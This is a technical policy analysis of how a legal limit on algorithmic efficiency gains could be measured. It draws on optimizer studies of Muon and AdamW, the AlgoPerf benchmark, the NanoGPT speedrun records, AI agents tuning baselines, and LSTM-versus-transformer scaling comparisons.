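The Nvidia team reports losses and test scores but no compute-equivalent gain, so the size of the gain remains unclear. The team also carried learning rates over with a formula that equalises update sizes, rather than searching for each optimizer's rate separately, a practice that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect for Muon. In the largest comparison, the Muon run's batch size was increased gradually to twice that of the AdamW run. Muon's average score was higher on coding tests (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0).

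Wen, Dang and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter models, and Muon with Hyperball reached a final loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. But they chose the settings for both runs by hand, a practice the first study had criticised.

Near a billion parameters, groups that tuned carefully measured Muon's speedup at 1.1 to 1.4 times. A legal limit of 1.5 would permit Muon at either figure, but would have restricted it at the originally claimed 2. If the limit were 1.25, whether Muon was permitted would depend on which group measured it.

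### AlgoPerf, a baseline kept by a standing body

Nado and colleagues concluded that experiments with self-reported baselines could not be relied on to be fair. They wanted a standard competition in which entrants do not know all the test tasks in advance, and pointed to a new working group at MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks. MLCommons now runs such a benchmark, AlgoPerf, which is probably the closest precedent for an official baseline.

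Dahl and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, defined eight fixed workloads, each combining a dataset, a model and a performance target. Algorithms compete to reach the targets quickly on prescribed hardware. In the first competition, for example, a training algorithm had 7,703 seconds to bring the held-out error of a model that predicts clicks on advertisements down to 0.123735. Kasimbeg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* that the organisers also randomly drew one altered version of a workload for each dataset. An algorithm fitted closely to the known workloads would do worse on these altered versions.

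AlgoPerf's targets came from extensive tuning experiments with several training algorithms, according to *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters* (2025). The targets thus represent performance that good tuning could reach at the time. Dahl and colleagues then tested several baseline algorithms. Each target was reached by at least one baseline, but no baseline reached all eight. NAdamW came closest with seven, and Dahl and colleagues called it the provisional state of the art.

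That result was for NAdamW tuned over a particular range of settings. Dahl and colleagues warn that they could have made either AdamW or NAdamW look better by choosing different ranges, even if every range had seemed reasonable beforehand. They consider the tuning protocol "an inseparable part of the training algorithm".

AlgoPerf has two sets of rules for tuning. Under one, entrants submit a range of settings with their algorithm and get a limited number of trials within it. Under the other, the algorithm has to find good settings by itself during the run, and it gets three times as long. Wen and colleagues note that in the competition, as in their own study, matrix-based optimizers and methods with Nesterov momentum trained faster than AdamW.

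MLCommons has since revised the benchmark. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes a new language-model workload, a move from eight Nvidia V100 chips to four A100s, and new time limits based on the competition results and the new hardware. A public changelog records every change. After a revision like this, somebody has to run the baseline again, because times on the old chips can't be compared with times on the new ones. Under a legal limit, the hardware change alone could alter a method's measured gain. Muon, for instance, spends extra time on matrix multiplication, so it would benefit from a chip that is especially fast at that operation.

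### What a designation would have to fix

Experience with AlgoPerf suggests that a regulator would have to define a baseline by its tuning procedure rather than a list of hyperparameter values. The best values for four of AdamW's settings change with scale, so values that suit a model with 130 million parameters would make a weak baseline at 1.2 billion. The procedure would have to specify which settings to search, their ranges, the number of trials and when to stop.

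The point at which tuning stops can noticeably change the measured speedup. Wen and colleagues ignored any improvement in loss of 0.003 or less. By the rough conversion used earlier for a loss of 3.3, 0.003 is worth about 2.3% of compute. If each of AdamW's eight settings could still be improved by that much, and the improvements compounded, the baseline would need about 20% more compute than necessary (1.023 to the eighth power is 1.20). A true gain of 1.3 would then be measured as about 1.56, which is above a limit of 1.5.

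A small tuning budget could favour one method over another. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares AdamW and Muon on small language and image models, with a fixed pool of candidate settings for each optimizer. With only one setting chosen at random from the pool, the expected result fell short of the best by 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. A regulator that allowed very few trials would therefore tend to underestimate Muon's gain.

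Batch size can reverse a ranking of optimizers even when the tuning is good. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), a variant of Soap had the lowest loss at the smallest of four batch sizes and Shampoo, an older matrix-based optimizer, had the lowest at the largest, even though both were retuned for each size. The regulator could prescribe one batch size, which would favour some methods, or let each method use its best one. In the second case, it would also have to set how many chips a run may use, because large batches are mainly useful for keeping many chips busy.

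A claimed speedup should also specify whether it is measured in tokens or time. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of optimizers, points out that a method may need fewer tokens and still take longer because each step is slower. Wen and colleagues counted tokens and cited earlier findings that a good implementation keeps the extra computation of matrix-based optimizers below 10% per step. With a token speedup of only 1.1×, an overhead close to 10% would cancel nearly all of the saving.

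Less efficient implementations can make the difference much larger. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Muon's update took more than half of the training time, and AdamW led on the language models in wall-clock time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar split for image-generation models with up to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower loss after the same number of steps, but AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time. A limit set in FLOP would not depend on particular chips and software, but it would ignore the time that chips spend exchanging data.

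### Who benefits from a strong baseline

Nado and colleagues blame weak baselines partly on research incentives, which reward new methods more than careful work on old ones. A legal limit would reverse that incentive, giving a laboratory that wanted to keep working on a new optimizer good reason to fund the kind of search that Wen and colleagues carried out for AdamW. Baselines would probably improve, but the laboratory could also favor the baseline unfairly, for example by giving it a thousand trials and the new optimizer five. Requiring an equal tuning budget for both would prevent this only if the regulator could check how many trials each method had received.

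The regulator could not copy AlgoPerf's rules unchanged, because they are written for entrants who want to win. Such an entrant, choosing the range of settings for its own algorithm, would try to include the good ones, but a laboratory hoping for a low measured gain could leave them out. The log might look normal, as it did when doubling the learning rate eliminated Soap's lead but left training stable. Someone other than the laboratory would have to choose the range and tune the new method.

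Competitors might do this willingly, since they would gain from a finding that a rival's method is restricted. They would look for the settings that make the method fastest, but they would also prefer a weak baseline, as authors do today. A regulator could let the laboratory tune the baseline and its competitors tune the new method, with equal budgets, so that each side tunes the recipe it wants to look good. However, the competitors would need the code, so the test would give them a method that the law might be about to prohibit. The result would also be provisional, because someone could later find better settings for either recipe.

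## The NanoGPT speedrun under fixed and updated baselines

A carefully tuned baseline is fair at the time of a comparison but falls behind as the field improves. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows how quickly this can happen. Contributors have published the dates and code of its records since May 2024, so anyone can compare an entry with either the contest's original recipe or the record it replaced.

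### The contest and its starting recipe

Contestants train a neural network on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its validation loss on FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, is 3.28 or lower. The target comes from llm.c, a project in which AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Karpathy's recipe took 45 minutes to train 124 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. Keller Jordan, who later introduced Muon in the contest, listed this recipe as the first record.

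*Modded-NanoGPT*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the contest's documentation from February 2025, lists only three rules. Entrants cannot change the stream of training and validation text. They cannot use extra compiler settings, some of which save a few seconds of training but need half an hour of preparation. They must also submit enough runs to show that the average loss is 3.28 or lower, at a significance level of 1%. They can change everything else, including the architecture, optimizer and batch size.

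METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the records in April 2026. By March, 36 contributors had submitted 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

### How much of the speedup was catching up

Karpathy's recipe was new in 2024, but the design of its model was five years old. Other researchers had since found many improvements, and the first twenty records came mostly from adopting them. Contestants added rotary embeddings, for example, which encode the order of tokens better, and an extra normalisation step inside the attention layers.

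METR's analyst reviewed the code behind each record with the help of an AI coding agent and sorted the records by where their main idea came from. Techniques taken directly from a paper or software library account for a factor of 6.7, substantial adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and ideas that originated in the contest for 1.6. These factors multiply to the total speedup of 31, apart from rounding. Muon is the best known of the contest's own ideas, and the first record to use it was 1.26 times as fast as the previous one. The contest's other original ideas together account for a factor of only about 1.3, although a third of the records since January 2025 fall in this category.

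When the baseline is old, every borrowed technique counts as progress. If the llm.c baseline had already included those techniques, the total speedup would have been about 4.6x instead of 31x.

The factor of 6.7 somewhat overstates the gain from catching up, because some of the imported techniques were new. In November 2024 a contestant adopted FlexAttention, a newly released tool for running attention layers efficiently, and cut the record from 7.2 minutes to 5.03. A regulator choosing a baseline in May 2024 could hardly have included it. The classification is also one analyst's judgement, and many records combine several changes.

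Starting from an even older baseline makes the total much larger. METR cites two estimates of the improvement since OpenAI first trained GPT-2 in 2019. Parker Whitfill estimates a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware, including gains from lower-precision arithmetic and faster attention code. Hans Gundlach estimates a roughly 75-fold reduction in cost. Yet both find that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 each year.

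### Muon against an old and a modern baseline

A modern baseline shows how much of a large gain belongs to the method itself. Srivastava (2025), in *modded-nanogpt-remixed*, derived two tuned recipes from the contest's code, one with AdamW and one with Muon. The AdamW recipe reaches the target in 10 minutes 15 seconds, and the Muon recipe reaches it in 6 minutes 7 seconds. With times converted to minutes, the Muon recipe's gains are:

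gain over llm.c = 45 / 6.12 ≈ 7.4

gain over tuned AdamW = 10.25 / 6.12 ≈ 1.7

The tuned AdamW recipe is 4.4 times as fast as llm.c, so Muon's speedup of 1.7 over that recipe becomes about 7.4 over llm.c. The llm.c figure therefore includes a factor of 4.4 that doesn't come from Muon. A legal limit of 1.5 would restrict Muon under either baseline, but a limit of 2 would restrict it only under the old one.

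Even 1.7 is higher than the gains of 1.1 to 1.4 in the controlled optimizer studies. One possible reason is that contestants had been developing the code around Muon since October 2024, so the code's other components may suit Muon better than AdamW.

*modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), an account of a student project at Yale, describes how this kind of bias affects contestants. The students tried about two dozen changes to the record recipe, including new optimizers, activation functions and learning-rate schedules, and most made it worse. Each replacement had to beat a component that others had tuned by hand for months. For instance, reshaping the end of the learning-rate schedule never helped, because each untuned shape was competing with a tuned one.

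The change that worked added a small correction to six attention layers. The students controlled it with 36 new parameters that all started at zero, so the model behaved exactly like the record model at the start of training and then learned how much of the correction to use. This took 0.6 seconds off the record of 81.8 seconds.

A regulator who tests a new method by swapping it into a highly tuned recipe would tend to underestimate its gain. A fair test would require retuning the rest of the recipe around the new method. Without retuning, the regulator could permit replacements that are actually large improvements.

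### Minutes as a proxy for compute

The contest measures time, whereas a compute-equivalent gain compares amounts of computation. On the same eight chips, the two measures agree only if both recipes keep the chips equally busy and use the same kind of arithmetic. Some records came only from using the chips more efficiently. Upgrading PyTorch, the software that runs the training, cut the time from 13.1 minutes to 12.0. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that reduced the record from 96.8 seconds to 95.2 by improving how the program reads memory and avoiding some repeated calculations.

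*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes with their estimated savings. None saved more than about 4 seconds, and the six it classes as engineering together accounted for about 9 of the 28 seconds saved.

Over longer periods, training time seems to be a reasonable proxy for compute. By February 2025 the time had fallen by a factor of 15, to 3 minutes, while the number of training tokens had fallen by a factor of almost 14, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. If the compute per token stayed about the same, most of the speedup came from using less compute.

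Small differences in time are less reliable. The Yale students ran the existing record on a rented machine with eight H100 chips and got 85.9 seconds, about 5% more than on the contest's official machine. They attribute the difference mostly to the hardware setup. The difference is as large as the average improvement from one record to the next.

In early 2025 the organisers also corrected how they timed runs, by banning a compiler setting and counting ten steps that had previously been left out. The existing record time went from 2.933 minutes to 2.997, although nobody had changed the method.

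### Updating the baseline after every record

Suppose a law restricted any method with a gain above 1.2. The limit of 1.5 in earlier examples would be too loose here, because none of the first twenty improvements was that large relative to the previous record. The table applies the 1.2 limit to the first four improvements on llm.c, using times from the record list in Ecosyste.ms.

| Improvement | Date | Minutes | Gain over llm.c | Gain over preceding record |
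|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, rotary embeddings | 6 June 2024 | 31.4 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Muon | 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | 1.81 | 1.26 |
| Improved version of Muon | 11 October 2024 | 22.3 | 2.02 | 1.12 |
| Four changes to the model | 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | 2.96 | 1.47 |

With llm.c as a fixed baseline, all four gains exceed the limit. If each record becomes the next baseline, the improved version of Muon falls within the limit with a gain of 1.12, but the other three gains still exceed it.

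Later steps were mostly smaller. Only two of the next sixteen records were more than 1.2 times as fast as their predecessors. One switched to FlexAttention, and the other combined new skip connections with several smaller changes. Of the first twenty improvements, the fifteen that would have passed multiply to a speedup of about 3.1 times.

From February 2025 to March 2026, another 56 records cut the time from 3 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Over the whole contest, each record sped up training by an average factor of about 1.05 (the 76th root of 31), and recent gains have often been smaller. Aster's record was a gain of less than 2%. If the baseline were updated after every record, most gains could therefore be small enough to pass, even as the total speedup reached a factor of 31.

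The few large steps would not be much of an obstacle either, since contestants could have divided some of them. The record of 14 October 2024 combined four changes to the model. If each had contributed equally, four separate records would each have had a gain of 1.10 and passed. The first improvement, a gain of 1.43, combined a better learning rate with rotary embeddings, and two equal steps of slightly less than 1.2 would have reached the same time. Muon and FlexAttention would have been harder to divide, because each was mainly a single new component.

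With a limit of 1.2 per step, nineteen permitted steps are enough for a 31-fold speedup. A regulator could prevent this by adding a limit on the total gain over a fixed baseline. If that limit were 3, for example, the architecture record of 14 October 2024 would just have passed, at 2.96. The next record, four days later, spread Muon's extra calculations across the eight chips, an engineering improvement that hardly anyone would call a breakthrough. Its gain over the preceding record was only 1.16, but it would have failed because it brought the total to 3.4, and a limit on the total applies however small the latest gain is.

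Updating the baseline after every record also changes which gains it can measure. Faster recipes train for fewer steps, and by May 2026 the record took only about 1,450. The Yale students tried several optimizers that need more than 1,500 steps before their running averages become useful. Such an optimizer could save a lot of compute in a longer training run and still look useless against this baseline. The fastest recipe for the contest's target is therefore a poor baseline for some methods that a regulator would want to test.

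### Updating the baseline once a year

Replacing the baseline on a fixed date each year is a compromise between these two approaches. The table uses the anniversary of llm.c's entry, 28 May, and keeps the limit of 1.2. A recipe exceeds the limit if it reaches the target more than 1.2 times as fast as the baseline.

| Year from 28 May | Baseline (minutes) | Fastest permitted time (minutes) | Record at the end of the year (minutes) |
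|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 45 | 37.5 | About 3.0 |
| 2025 | About 3.0 | About 2.5 | About 1.35 |
| 2026 | About 1.35 | About 1.13 | Not yet known |

In the first year, the rule would have restricted every improvement from 6 June 2024 onwards. By mid-December the record was 3.57 minutes, so a contestant who made that recipe 2% faster would have had an official gain of almost 13x. In the second year, the rule would have permitted improvements down to 2.5 minutes. The record stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025, then fell to 2.33 minutes, a gain of about 1.3x over the baseline.

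Updating the baseline on a fixed date each year works poorly for the speedrun because progress came in bursts. The record fell from 31.4 minutes to under 3 between early October 2024 and mid-January 2025, and then hardly moved for about half a year. The measured gain therefore depends heavily on the update date. In late January 2025, a contestant reached 2.933 minutes by reducing the batch size. This recipe has a gain of 15 if the baseline is updated every 28 May, but only 1.22 if it is updated every 1 January, because the baseline would then be the December record of 3.57 minutes.

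That last figure is so close to the limit that the contest's new timing rules could reverse the verdict. Under those rules the same recipe took 2.997 minutes, a gain of only 1.19 over the baseline's 3.57 minutes. If the regulator also retimed the baseline and it took the same few seconds longer, the gain would be 1.21. A change in timing rules, like AlgoPerf's change of chips, therefore requires rerunning the baseline.

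These calculations use the contest's actual history, which had no restrictions. A real limit would have changed that history, and how much depends on which recipes the regulator accepts as new baselines. If it accepts only permitted recipes, the best official time can improve by a factor of at most 1.2 each year. From 45 minutes in May 2024, it could have reached 37.5 minutes in May 2025 and about 31 in May 2026. If the regulator also accepts recipes developed abroad or in breach of the law, the baseline improves as fast as the field does, and a method restricted one year becomes legal at the next update.

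Yearly updating limits the pace only if the regulator measures whole recipes, as the speedrun does. If it instead tests each new method by adding it to the baseline separately, two unrelated methods with gains of 1.15 each would both pass, and a laboratory that used them together could get a gain of about 1.32 within the same year. Measuring whole recipes prevents this, but it makes a method's legal status depend on what its users combine it with.

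### The separate track for optimizers

The contest later added a track that isolates the optimizer. Contestants can change the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights and a few other settings, but not the model, data or batch size. Their score is the number of training steps needed to reach a loss of 3.28. Counting steps instead of time removes the influence of hardware, but an optimizer could still use extra computation in each step. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) therefore allows the model to process each batch only once in its version of the task.

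*Leaderboard*, a table for AI agents working on this track, lists Jordan's April 2026 baselines as 5,625 steps for AdamW and 3,600 and 3,500 for two Muon entries that differ only in learning rate and weight decay. AdamW took 1.6 times as many steps as the better Muon entry, a gain close to Srivastava's result.

Contestants soon improved the Muon baseline by tuning alone. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* used a version that takes 3,325 steps, and further tuning in June 2026 reduced this to 3,250. The June change is only 2.3%, but a change that small can determine whether a result is within a limit on gains. The best human result on the track in mid-May was 2,990 steps, a gain of 1.11 over the 3,325-step baseline and 1.09 over the retuned one. With a limit of 1.1, that result would have been allowed only under the retuned baseline.

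Retuning one baseline also distorts comparisons with the others. If the AdamW entry remained at 5,625 steps, Muon's apparent gain over AdamW rose from 1.6 to more than 1.7, although Muon itself had not changed. AdamW might improve with similar tuning, because its learning rate in the April entry (0.0015) was far below the best rate Wen and colleagues found at nearly the same model size, though in a different setup.

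The baseline's step count also depends on how much statistical certainty is required. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI developer Prime Intellect in August 2026, starts from the 3,250-step recipe but tests it more strictly, requiring eight runs on fixed random seeds with an average loss below 3.27859. A recipe would pass this test by luck about once in a thousand attempts. Under this test, the same recipe needs 3,290 steps. The study's best result was 2,726 steps, a gain of 1.207 over 3,290 steps but only 1.192 over 3,250. Anyone setting a limit of 1.2 would have to ensure that the baseline and the new recipe passed the same test.

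### Keeping the baseline strong with AI agents

Prime Intellect also provides the best evidence on the cost of keeping a baseline strong. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), two AI coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, worked on the optimizer track for about two weeks. Their roughly 10,000 training runs used about 14,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H200s, which would cost about $42,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Claude Code reached 2,930 steps and Codex 2,950, compared with the human record of 2,990.

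That is a small sum for a government agency, but the model is tiny, and an average run took only 1.4 chip-hours, or about ten minutes on eight chips. The longest runs in the study by Wen and colleagues took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP each. Running 10,000 of that size would take 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, fourteen times the amount at which MIRI's draft agreement bans a single training run. A regulator could do a search this large only on small models, and would have to use far fewer runs for larger ones.

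The agents are fairly well suited to maintaining a baseline. They were good at searching through settings and combining known methods, but when Prime Intellect told them in one phase to use only new ideas, they failed to improve the baseline. A regulator would mainly want the best combination of known techniques, so a lack of originality would matter less to it than to a laboratory.

When the agents tried a new optimizer, they did not always retune basic settings such as the learning rate first, so they abandoned some promising methods too early. In the first session they rejected Soap, an optimizer that did well in controlled studies, yet both agents' final recipes included a form of it. Codex sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had come down, which makes comparisons unreliable. Both agents tended to add components without checking whether the old ones still helped. When Prime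 Intellect had Claude Code remove unnecessary parts and search some settings again, its result improved by about 20 steps.

AI agents can also find errors that people have overlooked. METR reports that a system called Station discovered that the speedrun's compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings. Human contestants had missed the bug for months, even though the code was public and many people were trying to make it faster.

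The August study suggests that the cost is falling. Prime Intellect gave 18 AI models the baseline recipe and a machine with eight H200 chips, but no internet access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in 8.7 days. This took at most about 1,700 chip-hours, or $5,000 at the same assumed price, excluding the cost of using Fable. After the first day, Prime Intellect had chosen this run from several attempts, so the full cost of the result was higher.

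A baseline tuned by agents also depends on which model does the tuning. After 24 hours, Fable's best recipe took 3,010 steps and GPT-5.5's took 3,234. Two runs of the same model in the same setup differed by about 54 steps at that point. A regulator that specified only a tuning budget in hours would get a stronger baseline each time a better AI model came out. It could also specify the AI model, but laboratories would then tune their own recipes with newer ones.

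A more basic difficulty is that a regulator that used agents this way to maintain its baseline would be doing restricted research by the law's own measure, and publishing the baseline would give the results to everyone. Fable's gain over the starting baseline was 1.21, enough to exceed a limit of 1.2, and it came from changes to the optimizer as well as from better settings. Prime Intellect found nothing fundamentally new in any of the 153 runs, but the successful recipes included better ways of scaling the updates, limits on the size of weights, and averaging the weights near the end of training.

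The regulator could tell its agents to change only hyperparameters. Maintaining the baseline would then be legal, but the baseline would fall behind as laboratories combined known methods in better ways. The regulator could also keep the stronger recipe secret and tell applicants only the measured gain, but then they could not check the result.

At present the public gets a strong small baseline almost free, because contestants enjoy competing and can publish whatever works. A law banning publication of large improvements would reduce the supply of new recipes. In the May experiment, the agents relied heavily on recent human entries, and Prime Intellect concluded that they needed those entries to keep improving. Fable later got much further without internet access, closing about 82% of the gap between the baseline and a human claim of 2,600 steps that the contest had not yet accepted. A regulator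 could therefore replace some of the contestants' work with AI agents, but people had still found the fastest recipe.

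## How the reference architecture and its scale change the measured gain

The NanoGPT speedrun has a single target loss, so each record has only one gain over any earlier recipe. When researchers compare recipes at very different amounts of compute, the gain can change by an amount that depends on the baseline's architecture. Gundlach and colleagues studied this for the main language-model architectures of the past decade. By their account, the same series of models can show rapid progress against one baseline and none against another.

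### Three architectures

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) was the leading design for language models until about 2017. It reads text one token at a time, updating a fixed-size memory at each step. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so the work is hard to spread over many processors.

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. It compares each token directly with the tokens before it and processes a whole passage in parallel during training. A dense transformer uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts transformer, such as Soofi S, splits some layers into many sub-networks and sends each token to only a few of them, so it can have many more parameters than a dense one for the same computation per token.

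### Building the baselines

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on C4, a public collection of web text, with the same tokenizer. Their "modern" transformer uses components common today. Their "retro" transformer uses older versions of four of these: the activation function, the type and position of the normalisation steps, the encoding of word order, and the learning-rate schedule. Their LSTM follows a strong recipe from 2017.

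The models were tiny. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million, while even the NanoGPT speedrun started with a model of 124 million parameters. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips.

The team mainly tuned the learning rate. For each architecture, they tried eight rates at each of eleven model widths, using 5% of the usual training data for each trial. They then fitted a formula that predicts the best rate from the model's size. They took most other settings from earlier papers. This treated every architecture equally, but the search was much narrower than Wen and colleagues' search for AdamW, which covered eight settings.

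The team made one important change to the 2017 LSTM recipe by removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it doesn't memorise a small dataset. Dropout did more harm than good on plentiful web text, and removing it lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the team's fitted curve for LSTMs, that reduction is equivalent to using about eight times as much compute. A regulator who copied the historical recipe exactly would therefore have a far weaker baseline than one who adapted it to modern data. A regulator designating an old architecture would have to choose between the recipe as published and the best version that anyone can make now.

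### A gain that grows with compute

Two curves, in the form introduced earlier, summarise the results for the modern transformer and the LSTM:

transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

The transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Solving both equations for the same loss shows that the transformer's gain is proportional to its own compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Ten times as much compute thus multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

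The transformer's advantage over the LSTM depends on scale, so a single number cannot describe it. Gundlach and colleagues give figures ranging from 7.9 to 352.

| Point of comparison | Gain over the LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9 | Curves fitted to training runs |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29 | Curves fitted to training runs |
| Compute of leading models in 2017 | About 77 | Extrapolation |
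| Compute of leading models in 2023 | 352 | Extrapolation |

The figures of 7.9 and 29 come from scales in or near the range that the team trained. Even there, the gain depends on the method of comparison, and individual runs at a loss of 5.3 give 5.9 instead of 7.9. The figure of 352 is for a weaker transformer that has the retro components and an outdated rule for choosing model size, so the table understates how far ahead the modern transformer would be by 2023.

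A limit of 1.5 would restrict the transformer at every point in the table. A limit of 10 would permit it if the regulator compared the architectures at a loss of 5.3, but would restrict it if the comparison were at 4.4.

The extrapolated figures are much less certain than the others. In the current version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a combined gain of 3,360 at 2023 compute from all the innovations they consider. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, that total would be 485 or 35,860. The estimate has also changed between versions of the paper, and the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference still gives a total of 6,930.

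### The recipe around a component

Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave small gains. To measure each one, they replaced a component of the modern transformer with an older one. Moving normalisation from after each block to before it gave a gain of 1.87. Rotary embeddings gave 1.44, a newer activation function 1.17, and the choice of learning-rate schedule less than 1.05.

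The separate gains from the four changes that distinguish the modern transformer from the retro one multiply to 3.55, but the measured gain from all four together was only 1.33. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably do worse than in the original Model T because the rest of the car was designed for a different engine.

With a limit of 1.5, this leads to contradictory verdicts. The regulator would restrict the change in normalisation if it measured that change inside the modern recipe, but would permit the package containing it if it compared the two complete recipes. The verdict on the package is also uncertain, because its gain is 2.7 when measured from individual training runs. A designation would have to state whether the regulator adds a component to the old recipe, removes it from the new one, or compares the complete recipes.

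Gundlach and colleagues treat the package's gain as practically independent of scale, because the two transformers have similar exponents, 0.093 and 0.089. Over a large enough range of scales, however, even that difference would matter. If the exponents stayed the same, a gain of 1.33 at 10^15 FLOP would grow to roughly 3 at 10^24. A regulator can't determine from experiments on models this small whether they do stay the same.

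### Growth of 63% a year, or none

In the paper's central result, developers train a series of mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute each year but leave the recipe unchanged. The models' gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, because extra compute widens the gap between the two architectures. Their gain over a dense transformer stays at 2.

The table shows what a regulator would record over three years. The starting gain of 100 over the LSTM is made up for illustration.

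| Baseline | Gain in the first year | Gain three years later | Verdict at a limit of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100 | 433 | Restricted |
| Dense transformer | 2 | 2 | Restricted |
| Mixture-of-experts transformer | 1 | 1 | Permitted |

An LSTM baseline would make a limit of 1.5 useless, since nearly every current model would exceed it. The regulator might instead track how fast the gain rises and treat a yearly increase of more than 50% as a sign of restricted research. But developers would then break the rule just by training last year's recipe with more compute.

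An LSTM is also impractical as a baseline for large models. To confirm a gain of 100 for a transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP, somebody would have to train an LSTM with 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft agreement allows for any run.

A dense transformer is a more useful baseline, but a limit of 1.5 would still restrict every mixture-of-experts model, and that design is now common. With a mixture-of-experts baseline, ordinary practice would have a gain of 1 and the limit would apply only to improvements beyond it. The regulator would then have to specify more, including the number of sub-networks and how the model distributes tokens among them.

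The growth rate of zero follows from the assumption that mixture-of-experts models give a constant gain of 2. Gundlach and colleagues took that figure from the literature without training any such models, and they acknowledge that newer designs might have scale-dependent gains. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain over a dense model keeps rising with compute. The estimated gain is 7 at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20 at 10^20 FLOP in the other. If either is right, an unchanged series of models would show some apparent progress against a dense transformer too. The growth rate would still depend on the baseline, but a dense transformer would not be the neutral choice it appears to be in the table.

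### Dividing compute between model and data

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan published a rule that puts most additional compute into a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Later research, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, concluded that Kaplan's team got the rule wrong because it tested small models, left some parameters out of the count, and kept the warm-up the same length in every run.

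Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching rules without training any models. They assumed that DeepMind's formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D tokens is correct:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For a given amount of compute, Kaplan's rule and the formula's optimum give different values of N and D. The gain is the compute used under Kaplan's rule divided by the compute the optimal split needs to reach the same loss. Their equations give the following results.

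| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's split | Chinchilla split | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.27 billion parameters, 6 billion tokens | 0.23 billion parameters, 7 billion tokens | 1.0 |
| 10^21 | 7.7 billion parameters, 22 billion tokens | 1.8 billion parameters, 91 billion tokens | 1.8 |
| 10^23 | 220 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 15 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 7 |

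At 10^19 FLOP the two rules nearly agree, so a regulator who tested the Chinchilla rule at that scale would have found little or no gain. The gain passes 1.5 at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP and is far above 1.5 at 10^23. The Chinchilla rule contains no new component, so a list of approved techniques might also omit it.

The baseline recipe therefore needs both an architecture and a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. If the regulator scaled up an old recipe by Kaplan's rule, every new method would get credit for a correction that developers made in 2022. The Chinchilla split may also be the wrong baseline for companies that deliberately train smaller models for longer because they are cheaper to run. Their recipes would look inefficient by the official measure even if those recipes served the companies better.

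### Estimating progress from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to measure progress without choosing a reference recipe. They collected published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula to them. In the formula, better methods have the same effect as a larger model and more data:

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

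N_eff = N · e^(a·(Y − Y0)), D_eff = D · e^(b·(Y − Y0))

Y is the year a model came out, Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. The compute needed for a given loss then halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years. The estimated halving time was about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. In a later version, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Halving every 8 months over the whole period gives a gain of about 22,000-fold.

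The formula measures progress by calendar year, although leading models also used more compute nearly every year. Byrnes (2026) gives an example of the consequence in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale. If developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only trained larger ones, the method would still record a further tenfold improvement in algorithms by 2025.

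A commenter on the post objected that the dataset includes models of different sizes from the same years, so the formula could in principle separate time from compute. He added that the two are so strongly correlated that the results are very noisy. Ho and colleagues had tested versions of the formula with different or changing exponents, which predicted held-out results almost as well as the chosen version, so the historical record alone does not settle the question. According to Byrnes, Ho has since endorsed the main point about scale-dependent gains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with some reservations about the experiments.

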